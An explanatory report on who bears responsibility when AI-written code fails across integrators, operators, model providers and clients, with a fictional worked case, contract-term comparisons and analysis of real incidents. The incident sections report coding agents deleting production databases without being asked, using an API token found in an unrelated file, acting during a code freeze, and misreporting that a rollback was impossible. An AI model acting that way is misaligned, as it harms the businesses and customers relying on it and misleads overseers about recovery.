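# Assigning responsibility when AI-written software fails in multi-vendor delivery chains

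## Who is in the chain and what responsibility means

Business software often involves a chain of companies. One designs and builds it, another keeps it running, and a third uses it to serve its own customers. When an AI model writes the code, the company that trained the model is also part of the chain. AI-written code here means code, configuration or commands that an AI model produced, whether or not a person reviewed them. If such code fails, the companies have to settle who repairs the system, who bears the loss and who must change how they work. Contracts, courts, statutes and insurance policies each settle some of these questions, and they sometimes conflict.

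### The parties and what each controls

The model provider trains the AI model and runs it as an online service. It decides how to train and test the model and when to replace it with a new version. The coding-tool vendor uses that model to build a product for programmers, either an editor that suggests code or a coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes software changes and runs commands with limited supervision. Sometimes the model provider and the coding-tool vendor are the same company.

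The integrator is the firm the client hires to design, build and connect its software. It usually sets the coding agent's tasks and decides which code to accept. The managed-services firm then deploys, monitors and maintains the software, and it normally has access to the live system and the backups. Both firms rely on an infrastructure provider, which rents out servers, storage and network capacity but does not choose what runs on them. The client sets the requirements and has a large say in how much testing to pay for. The client's own customers control nothing in the chain, though they may be the first to notice a failure.

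These boundaries vary between deals. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for installing AI agents in a company's business processes, describes integrators that only advise, others that build, and others that stay on to operate what they built. The guide assumes that the client signs its own contract with the AI supplier and lets the integrator use the tools under that contract. In other deals the integrator brings the tool, and the client has no contract with the company whose model wrote its software, which matters when somebody wants to claim money.

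"Chain" is also a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to chart relationships between about 9,700 organisations. They concluded that "network" is a better description, because many firms hold several roles and supply one another. Their search started from 36 large model providers and its coverage is densest around them, so it is a weaker guide to the integrators and managed-services firms further down.

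Knowledge, like control, is spread across the parties in the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide the parties into developers, who train a model, deployers, who adapt it, users, who put it to work, and recipients, who experience its effects but had no part in producing them. Developers know their model's weak points but not how others will use it, and users, who know their own purposes, may never hear of those weak points. The division fits software delivery only loosely, since the integrator uses the coding agent while the client uses the software it produces.

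### One code change, and the worked case

The worked case is a fictional failure with fictional figures. A client needs its customer database reorganised, so an engineer at the integrator asks a coding agent to write a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing records into the new structure. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the engineer who sets the task keeps goal autonomy, while the agent has solution autonomy because it works out the steps itself.

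The agent reads the existing code, writes the script and submits it for review. The script contains a fault, but the integrator gives merge approval, the recorded decision to accept a code change into the main version of the software. Nothing has touched the client's live data yet.

The client has waived the next safeguard, a staging test, which is a trial run on a copy of the live system. The managed-services firm then deploys the migration without first testing that the backups restore. The script damages live records, the backups turn out to be unusable, and a fault that should have taken an evening to fix becomes a long outage. The infrastructure provider's servers run normally throughout.

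The client loses $10m. Repair and refunds to its customers account for $3m, and lost profit for the other $7m. The model provider also supplied the coding tool, and only the integrator has a contract with it. The division of fault is an assumption too:

| Party | Part in the failure | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Approved the faulty migration | 50% |
| Managed-services firm | Deployed it without testing that the backups restore | 25% |
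| Client | Waived the staging test | 20% |
| Model provider, also the coding-tool vendor | Supplied the agent that wrote the migration | 5% |

In a real dispute, the parties would fight over those percentages before anything else. Holding them fixed shows how each contract or legal rule applies to the same facts.

### Five meanings of responsibility

In 1968, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed that the word "responsible" has several meanings, using a story about a drunken sea captain that Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, although he held the winter storms responsible. Criminal and civil courts then found him responsible in two further, legal senses.

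Writers on AI have followed Hart's pattern. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), adds a fifth type, virtue, which concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is. For commercial software, it is more useful to leave out virtue and separate contract debts from other legal liability. The five types are then having caused the failure, having to repair it, owing money under a contract, being legally liable in other ways, and deserving blame. Contract debts are separate because a contract, with few exceptions, creates duties only between its parties, and because those parties can limit in advance what they will owe.

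Causing the failure is the widest of these. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The test does not rank causes by importance. In the worked case, the faulty script, the approval, the untested backups and the missing staging test were together enough to produce the loss, and if any one had been absent, the rest would not have been enough. All four companies are therefore causes. The coding agent is also a cause, but no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so it cannot owe anyone anything and the inquiry has to move on to the companies around it.

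A company's duty to repair the failure depends on its role. The managed-services firm would normally have to restore the service because it has the access, even if its own work had been perfect. The integrator would have to correct the script. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists three predictable ways such duties go wrong: nobody has the task, two parties both have it, or nobody has told the party that has it. Checking that backups restore is easily missed in this way, because the builder may assume it is an operations job while the operator relies on the builder's tests.

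A party usually owes money under a contract only if it broke a promise, and it must have made that promise to the party now claiming. The client in the worked case can seek compensation under its contracts with the integrator and the managed-services firm. It has no contract claim against the model provider, however faulty the agent's work was.

Legal liability is a separate meaning of responsibility and covers claims that do not need a contract. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the main basis for such claims is negligence. The claimant has to show that the other side owed it a duty of care, that a breach of that duty caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Porter and colleagues therefore treat causation as a necessary condition of liability. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed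 to the harm itself, as *What's my role?* points out, although the employee's wrong must still have caused the harm. Strict liability can also apply without fault. Johnson's example is a company that pays for a defect in its product although it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Showing that someone deserves blame is harder than showing that they caused harm. In another of Johnson's examples, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack has caused the accident but may not be blameworthy. For blame, Porter and colleagues require that the person could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a standard of care. Some philosophers think AI makes these conditions increasingly hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that there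 is a growing "responsibility gap", because the less people can control a technology directly, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Porter and colleagues reply that responsibility must then trace back to the people and institutions that designed, approved and deployed the system, or no one will be responsible. Their answer looks better in the worked case, because the companies made several ordinary decisions that they could have made differently.

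So the five kinds of responsibility can easily fall on different people and firms. The integrator's engineer helped cause the failure and may deserve some blame, but the integrator owes the money, and a technician at another firm spends the night restoring the database.

### The vocabulary of the contracts

A warranty is a contractual promise about the quality of what a supplier delivers. Under a New York statute on sales of goods, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), any factual statement or promise about the goods is an express warranty if it "becomes part of the basis of the bargain". An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim, such as a claim that the software infringes a copyright.

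A liability cap is the most a party must pay under a contract, often a multiple of the fees. Many contracts also exclude consequential loss, such as lost profit, though the term's legal meaning varies between jurisdictions. The American rule on defective goods, for example, as reproduced in the open casebook library H2O, sets ordinary damages at the difference between the value of the goods accepted and the value they would have had as warranted. It treats consequential damages as a separate item that the buyer may recover "in a proper case". In the worked case, the $7m of lost profit is the part of the loss most likely to fall under such an exclusion.

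Back-to-back terms are subcontract terms that mirror what the supplier has promised its own customer. An integrator that has promised the client sound software will want the same promise from the company that supplies its coding agent. If it cannot get that promise, it bears the uncovered risk. Mayer Brown describes indemnities from AI providers as typically narrow and heavily conditioned, and advises the parties to decide in the contract who will bear or insure the risk that those indemnities leave uncovered.

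Mayer Brown also proposes dividing risk so that the party with the right and the practical ability to make a decision generally bears more of the consequences. The assumed shares in the worked case roughly follow this principle, with the largest falling on the firm that set the task and approved the result. Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is often difficult to apply, because many causes of failure lie outside any one party's full control. Liability caps complicate it further. If an integrator's liability is capped based on its fees, and those fees are small compared with the harm an autonomous agent can do, the division of losses will have little to do with who controlled what.

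### Why the responsible party is hard to find

Political theorists described this problem before software engineers did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands: because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions of holding the person at the top responsible or holding everybody responsible collectively. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed, and which excuses were valid.

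The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four levels at which she saw it arise. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and take others from outside. Finished systems depend on other systems, and a fault may lie in the hardware, in the code or between the two. The most visible cause of a failure is therefore often far from the important decision. In the worked case, the visible cause is the managed-services firm running the script, but half the fault lies with the integrator's earlier approval. Machine learning adds another layer because the model inside the product is also the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms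 as "an addressable technical challenge".

When a failure can't be traced to its source, the person closest to it may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, as the control-room operators were after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues discuss the legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest operator absorbs the liability, often because they are the easiest party to sue. In software delivery, the obvious candidate is the engineer who approves the merge. Elish's examples come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and the analogy to software holds only under certain conditions. It fits an engineer who has ten minutes to review thousands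 of lines, but one who had enough time and information and still approved the change unread deserves a good part of the blame.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) defines the accountability horizon as "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. The model provider cannot foresee every use of its model, and its customers cannot inspect how it trained and tested the model. As a result, often nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risk reliably. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it passes between companies and requiring AI providers to learn more about their customers, but they do not expect either measure to remove the problem easily.

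A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model ahead of any user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt and can see only that one, although all the prompts together shape what the model produces. So an integrator may be reviewing code that an agent wrote under instructions the integrator has never read.

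Better disclosure would help with that, but Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only from how different companies' technologies interact, and may not appear until the system is in use. The worked case is partly similar, because the provider could not know that the client had waived the staging test, and the client could not directly see the backups.

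## What past failures show about who could have prevented them

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The founder and the infrastructure provider both published accounts of what went wrong, so outsiders can tell fairly well which company controlled which safeguard. Amazon's outages of December 2025 and March 2026 are harder to judge because the only public information comes from press statements and leaks.

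### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS built and ran its own software, so it did the work of both the integrator and the managed-services firm. Its clients were the rental businesses. The coding-tool vendor was Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway was the infrastructure provider. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, confused these roles and described Cursor as Railway's product.

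The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion to 24 April. The fullest description is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging (trial) environment when it found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

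To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give instructions to an online service without a person logging in. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent the token with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, all within nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using.

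Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within 10 minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Crane and Cooper got in touch on Sunday, and both told Leib that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes. So the data had existed somewhere in Railway's systems all weekend. If someone at Railway had found this out on Friday afternoon, the rental firms would probably have avoided most of the disruption, regardless of what the agent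 had done.

### Where the accounts disagree

Railway gave its version on the Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The post confirms the main sequence of events. The request carried a valid token, and the API treated it like a request from any other script. Railway also conceded that it handled deletions inconsistently, since customers had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and final.

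The two sides disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS had used the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job needed.

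Railway's correction is accurate, but the narrower token might not have helped. A company usually attaches web domains to its live system, so a token restricted to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. Managing domains safely would have required a token limited to that operation, and Abdelwahab's list includes no such limit for ordinary tokens. The permissions it describes as granular belong to a separate login method for outside apps.

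The other dispute is about the backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the API call had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. That is hard to reconcile with the company's documentation. Railway's *Backups* still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The August 2026 version of a Railway database guide also warned that backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deleting the volume. A customer who had read the documentation carefully would have had no reason to expect the recovery that PocketOS eventually got.

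In the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, posted before the incident, another customer, tlonny, worried that accidentally wiping the production volume would also delete the backups. Another user replied that protecting them did not seem possible. Railway therefore had a public warning that its design could turn one mistake into a total loss. PocketOS also had a written warning, though Crane complained that it was buried in the documentation.

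Critics blamed PocketOS itself. One reader of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) commented, "You are responsible for your system." Information Age reports that Crane replied to those who said PocketOS had given the agent too much access by saying the agent had found the access itself. In an exchange quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane admitted that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake, but compared PocketOS to a driver who had paid for airbags that turned out not to exist.

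The critics are right about the key, because only PocketOS could have kept it off a machine where an agent was working, and separating live systems from test systems is a precaution that predates AI. Their case is weaker on how much the key could do, given what Railway conceded. The airbag comparison fits Cursor better than Railway. In the documentation Crane quotes, Cursor promised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. Railway openly documented the limit of its backups, although Crane objects that the company still marketed them as a way to keep data safe.

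### What each party could have done

The table takes each missing control separately and asks whether it would have stopped the loss if everything else had stayed the same.

| Party | Control it lacked | Would it alone have stopped the loss? | What the party said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent found another way in | Admitted the mistake but blamed Railway and Cursor for missing safeguards | Showed a revised set-up in a later interview |
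| PocketOS | A recent backup outside Railway | Largely; only data newer than the copy would have been missing | Had not known that the backups shared the volume | As above |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | A block on destructive commands that the model could not bypass | Yes, if it covered requests to another company's API | No statement reported that week | No change reported |
| Anthropic | A model that reliably stops and asks before deleting | Yes, but a provider cannot guarantee this | No statement reported that week | No change reported |
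| Railway | A delay before API deletions took effect | Yes for the data, though a short outage was still likely | Conceded that its website had the delay and its API did not | 48-hour delay on API deletions, and a delay on deleting the backups |
| Railway | A token limited to managing domains | Yes | Said that narrower tokens existed but that its design did not make the choice clear | Promised to review how customers choose a token |

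The claim that Cursor and Anthropic were silent comes from Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reported seeing no statement from either company by the time Railway had recovered the data. The table omits the rental firms, which could have kept their own copies of upcoming bookings but had no say in any of the technical choices.

Any one of several of these controls would have prevented the loss, so almost every company in the chain can truthfully say that another could have stopped it. The controls differ in how many people they protect. PocketOS could protect only itself by moving its token, while Railway's delay protects all of Railway's customers, including those who never read the documentation. Railway introduced the delay within days, long before any court could have ruled on liability. Changing the model would have protected the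 most people, but it is also the least dependable control, because a model that almost always asks before acting may still sometimes fail to ask.

Railway's delay has limits too. It helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, as PocketOS did almost at once. It would not have helped in the worked case, where the faulty migration damaged records inside the database but did not delete the storage. Testing that the backups restore, which the managed-services firm skipped in that case, might not have saved PocketOS, because its backups could have passed every restore test for as long as the volume existed. PocketOS needed to check whether it could recover after losing the volume.

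An earlier incident involved fewer companies. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an online service for building software with AI, deleted a user's production data despite a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Replit could make all three changes itself because it controlled both the agent and the databases. No single company in the PocketOS incident had that control, since Anysphere could not change Railway's API and Railway could not change what Cursor allowed its agent to do.

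### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon builds AI coding tools and its engineers use them on Amazon's own systems, so one company fills the roles that a delivery chain spreads over several firms. Even so, Amazon and the press have disagreed twice over whether AI was to blame for a failure.

The earlier case involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times investigation based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers had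 not needed the second approval such changes normally require.

Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and "not AI". It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

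These accounts differ less on the facts than they seem to. Amazon's reply, as published, does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also described permissions that were too wide. The dispute is over whether to call the agent's action or the permissions the cause. Both were causes under the test that Porter and colleagues use, because the agent could not have deleted the system with narrower permissions, and the wide permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a less drastic solution. "User error" is also an odd description of a missing rule, since the company, not the engineer, decides whether changes to live systems need a second person's approval. Amazon made peer review for production access mandatory afterwards.

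Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the same failure, but that claim is only about what is possible. An engineer with excessive permissions may well hesitate before deleting a customer system, and prevention depends on how often an agent would also stop before doing so.

The accounts of a second incident differ more. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had contributed to an outage after engineers let it resolve an issue without human intervention. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also reports a narrower reply, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which does not rule out an internal failure.

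*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them left shoppers unable to check out or access their account details and product prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the failures originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, and the Financial Times had seen both versions.

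In its public statement, Amazon said the operational problems were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The line deleted from the early draft does not disprove Amazon's account. The deletion may have properly corrected an unsupported guess, or it may have removed a finding that somebody did not want to circulate. Outsiders cannot tell which without the incident records behind the draft.

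Amazon's denial also depends on what counts as AI-written code. If the tool only explained how a system worked and the engineer then wrote a faulty change, the denial is right. If the tool's advice included a command that the engineer ran, that command would be AI-written code under a definition that includes commands. Amazon did not specify in its statement whether the advice included one.

Amazon also said it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Yet NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Both accounts can be true if the new rule applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Roytburg adds that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for these systems,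 had acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

The wiki incident may be the more useful of the two cases for a chain of separate companies. Amazon owned the outdated page, the tool that relied on it and the deployment process that let the change through, and it employed the engineer who trusted the tool. In an outsourced project, the client might own the wiki, a vendor might supply the tool, the integrator might employ the engineer, and the managed-services firm might run the deployment process. Each company could then describe the failure accurately but leave out its own part in it.

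### The November 2026 outages

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 pointed to another way AI can be involved in software failures. Banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly blamed the outages on rushed patches for flaws that AI had found. Microsoft traced its own outage to a fault that was already in the software but had not yet caused trouble.

Even if AI found a flaw, a person may have written the patch, or a coding agent may have, or one may have edited the other's work. Only the patch's history can show which. AI could still have contributed to the failure without writing any code, if it found flaws faster than engineers could test the repairs. In that case, the firms that released the patches and those that installed them were best placed to prevent the failure, since both could have tried the patches on a few machines first. Waiting is also risky,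 because an attacker may find the same flaw. Microsoft's explanation covers only Microsoft's outage, so it is not evidence for or against what the banks reported about theirs.

### Whether AI-written code fails more often

None of these cases shows that AI-written code fails more often than code written by people. The news covers failures such as a deleted database but not the thousands of changes that cause no trouble, so a list of incidents can't give a failure rate. Amazon said after the Kiro outage that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the internal document of March 2026 described a pattern of AI-assisted incidents. Neither the statement nor the document included the total number of changes, which is needed to check either claim.

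In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared AI-assisted and human-only code in 470 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from open-source projects. It found about 10.8 issues per pull request in the 320 that AI had helped to write and about 6.5 in the 150 that it classed as human-only, a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 1. CodeRabbit profits from concern about AI-written code, and it could not be certain that the human-only pull requests were written without AI. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of work.

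More importantly, CodeRabbit counted problems visible at review, and those that reviewers catch harm nobody. If the ratio holds in commercial projects, the integrator has a reason to spend more on reviewing AI-written changes, but a client can't use the ratio to estimate how many more outages to expect.

Other evidence from 2026 is less relevant. The security vendor Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 86% expected AI agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year, as Information Age reports. Its results are opinions about the future, and it did not measure code. In a preprint released in February, researchers from American universities gave agents access to file systems, email and other accounts, and saw some of them take destructive actions on the system. The experiment confirms that this can happen, as it did at PocketOS, but it had no group of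 human engineers doing the same tasks, so it cannot show whether agents or people make such mistakes more often. A better study would follow similar changes, under similar review, from merge approval to any later incident.

### What postmortems cannot settle

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from somebody with an interest in them. The company that had the incident usually writes the postmortem, an account of what happened, its causes and the changes that followed. Railway also uses its post to promote its own products for AI agents, and asserts that an agent using one of them cannot "go rogue". Crane had already contacted lawyers when writing about the incident, and PocketOS's recent data was still missing. Crane complains in the post that Railway's chief executive had not responded publicly, but quotes the executive's reply on X a few paragraphs earlier. *Learnings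 from when an AI agent goes rogue*, from ServiceNow, which sells software for governing AI agents, concludes that the architecture failed, not the model. Crane later opened the rules file, the token's location and the session log on camera for it.

A company with a stake in how blame is assigned can still give a true account. Railway's admission that its API lacked the delay and Crane's admission about the production key are convincing because each hurts the party making it. Claims that shift blame to another company need support from other sources. Amazon's statements need particular care because the company does not normally argue in public about what caused its outages. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* says its writer could not recall AWS ever before publishing a demand that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption.

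Many engineering teams also deliberately avoid blame in postmortems so that staff will report their mistakes without fear of punishment. This makes repairs easier, but it also makes it harder to work out who is liable. For example, Railway wrote in its post that "the token was provisioned with account scoped access". That wording leaves out both PocketOS, which created the token, and Railway, which designed the process for creating it. An engineer can prevent a repeat knowing only that the token was too powerful, but a lawyer needs to know who chose that level of access, what the screen showed at the time and whether either company had promised the other anything about it.

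A company can explain little beyond its own systems, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Railway could describe exactly how its API handled the request, but Abdelwahab could say little about why the agent sent it beyond general remarks on how agents behave.

The agent's own explanation does not reliably fill that gap. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as a written confession. But a language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing from the text it has been given. After a set of safety rules, a record of a disastrous command and an angry question, it is likely to produce an admission of guilt whatever led to the command. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane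 whether the answer came from the original session or from a new one, where the model would have been interpreting a log from another session.

The confession is also flawed because the agent admitted breaking a rule that, read literally, did not apply. The rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API without using git, a system for tracking versions of code. Other rules in PocketOS's file may have covered the deletion, but a lawyer for Anysphere or Anthropic would quickly notice that this one did not.

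Vanlightly recounts a more practical error by Replit's agent, which told the user after deleting the database that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost had he believed the agent. A session log is better evidence than either agent's account of itself because it can show which file an agent opened and which command it ran next, though not why.

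## What AI coding tool terms leave with the customer

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane complained that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that had not stopped the agent. The terms of service, the standard contract a company accepts when it starts using a tool, largely determine whether such a complaint can lead to compensation. The "customer" in that contract is the company that signed up, which in the worked case is the integrator, not the client.

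### How the clauses fit together

Suppliers of AI coding tools usually let the customer own the code. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, gives the customer whatever rights Anthropic has in the model's output. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 does the same. An integrator needs those rights before it can hand the code to its client. But ownership also brings the customer risk, because OpenAI treats output as the customer's content and accepts no liability for it.

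The customer must also check what it receives. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide whether output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using it. OpenAI makes its customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". In the worked case, the integrator made that check when it approved the merge, so the provider can answer a complaint about the faulty script by saying the integrator accepted it.

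Anthropic provides both its service and the output "as is", meaning that it makes no promise about their quality. It also disclaims the promises that the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as merchantability, roughly a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use.

Anthropic also limits damages. It excludes lost profits, revenue and data, among other things, and caps the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply to negligence as well as breach of contract, except where statutes override them.

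Suppose the integrator paid the provider $100,000 for the coding agent in the year before the failure. If the provider bore 5% of the fault, its share of the $10m loss would be $500,000. Excluding lost profit would reduce that to $150,000, and the cap would reduce it to $100,000. But the integrator would probably get nothing, because the provider never promised that the script would work.

Customers may even have to indemnify the provider. OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims related to their content or to the applications they build on its service. If the client sued the provider for negligence over the damaged records, a provider with OpenAI's terms could ask the integrator to defend the case and pay any award, and the 12-month cap would not limit that payment.

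Anthropic requires less of its customers. They cover claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses, so Anthropic would have to argue that the client's claim related to the engineer's instructions and not just to the agent's script. Both companies also require arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, so an integrator sued by its client can't normally bring the provider into the same proceedings.

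### Treude's comparison of nine tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools. Treude drew the tools from industry lists and an earlier survey of 90 systems, keeping those with public terms. Two researchers read the documents separately and sorted the clauses under ownership, liability, data use, and wording that anticipates automated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed. Treude last accessed the documents on 12 February 2026.

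Treude reports that the suppliers of all nine tools gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. The evidence for Amazon's tool is thin because the only Amazon document in the set is a 2023 service level agreement, a type of contract that normally covers availability, and Treude quotes nothing from it.

Suppliers differed more in how much legal risk they pushed onto users. Replit required users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of its platform. JetBrains required them to cover claims about both inputs and outputs. Cursor's requirement covered unauthorised use, breaches of the law and content that users submitted. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims about output, provided they had not disabled or ignored its safety features.

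Several of the documents are not ones an integrator would normally sign. For Anthropic, Treude used the consumer terms and reports a cap of the greater of the amount paid and $100. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), only payments from the previous six months count towards that amount. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to Cursor users whose employer has no separate agreement, set the same limit. Treude's study is good evidence that the basic pattern is common, but it provides little evidence of what a large business could recover.

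### What businesses get

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Larger customers can still sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which the table compares with the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's protection for output is in its separate *Service terms* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anysphere (Cursor) |
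|---|---|---|---|
| Version | May 2025; output indemnity as of 13 November 2026 | As online on 23 November 2026 | As online on 4 December 2026 |
| Warranty about performance | Service matches its documentation in all material respects | None | Service performs substantially as documented |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
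| When the supplier's cap does not apply | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
| Named exclusions | Lost profit | Lost profit, revenue and data, among others | Lost profit, revenue and data, even if direct |
| Indemnity for the customer | Claims that the service or output infringes intellectual property | Claims that paid use, training data or output infringes intellectual property | Claims that the service or output infringes intellectual property |
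| Main ways to lose cover for output | Changing it, combining it with other products, ignoring filters, or having no right to the input | Claims arising from changes, combinations, inputs, or patents in the output | Infringement linked to changes or combinations, disabling filters, or having no right to the input |

OpenAI's newer Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms. In the passages the site quotes, customers still own the output and OpenAI still excludes consequential damages. The site's automated summary also lists a 12-month cap. Anthropic's business terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas.

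The GitHub and Google terms that Treude studied follow a similar outline. GitHub's Copilot terms, dated October 2024 and April 2025, make users responsible for ensuring that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Google's general terms of May 2024 let users keep the rights they hold in their content and include standard disclaimers. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, among the suppliers that had introduced protection against copyright claims by the end of 2023, though generally not for free versions.

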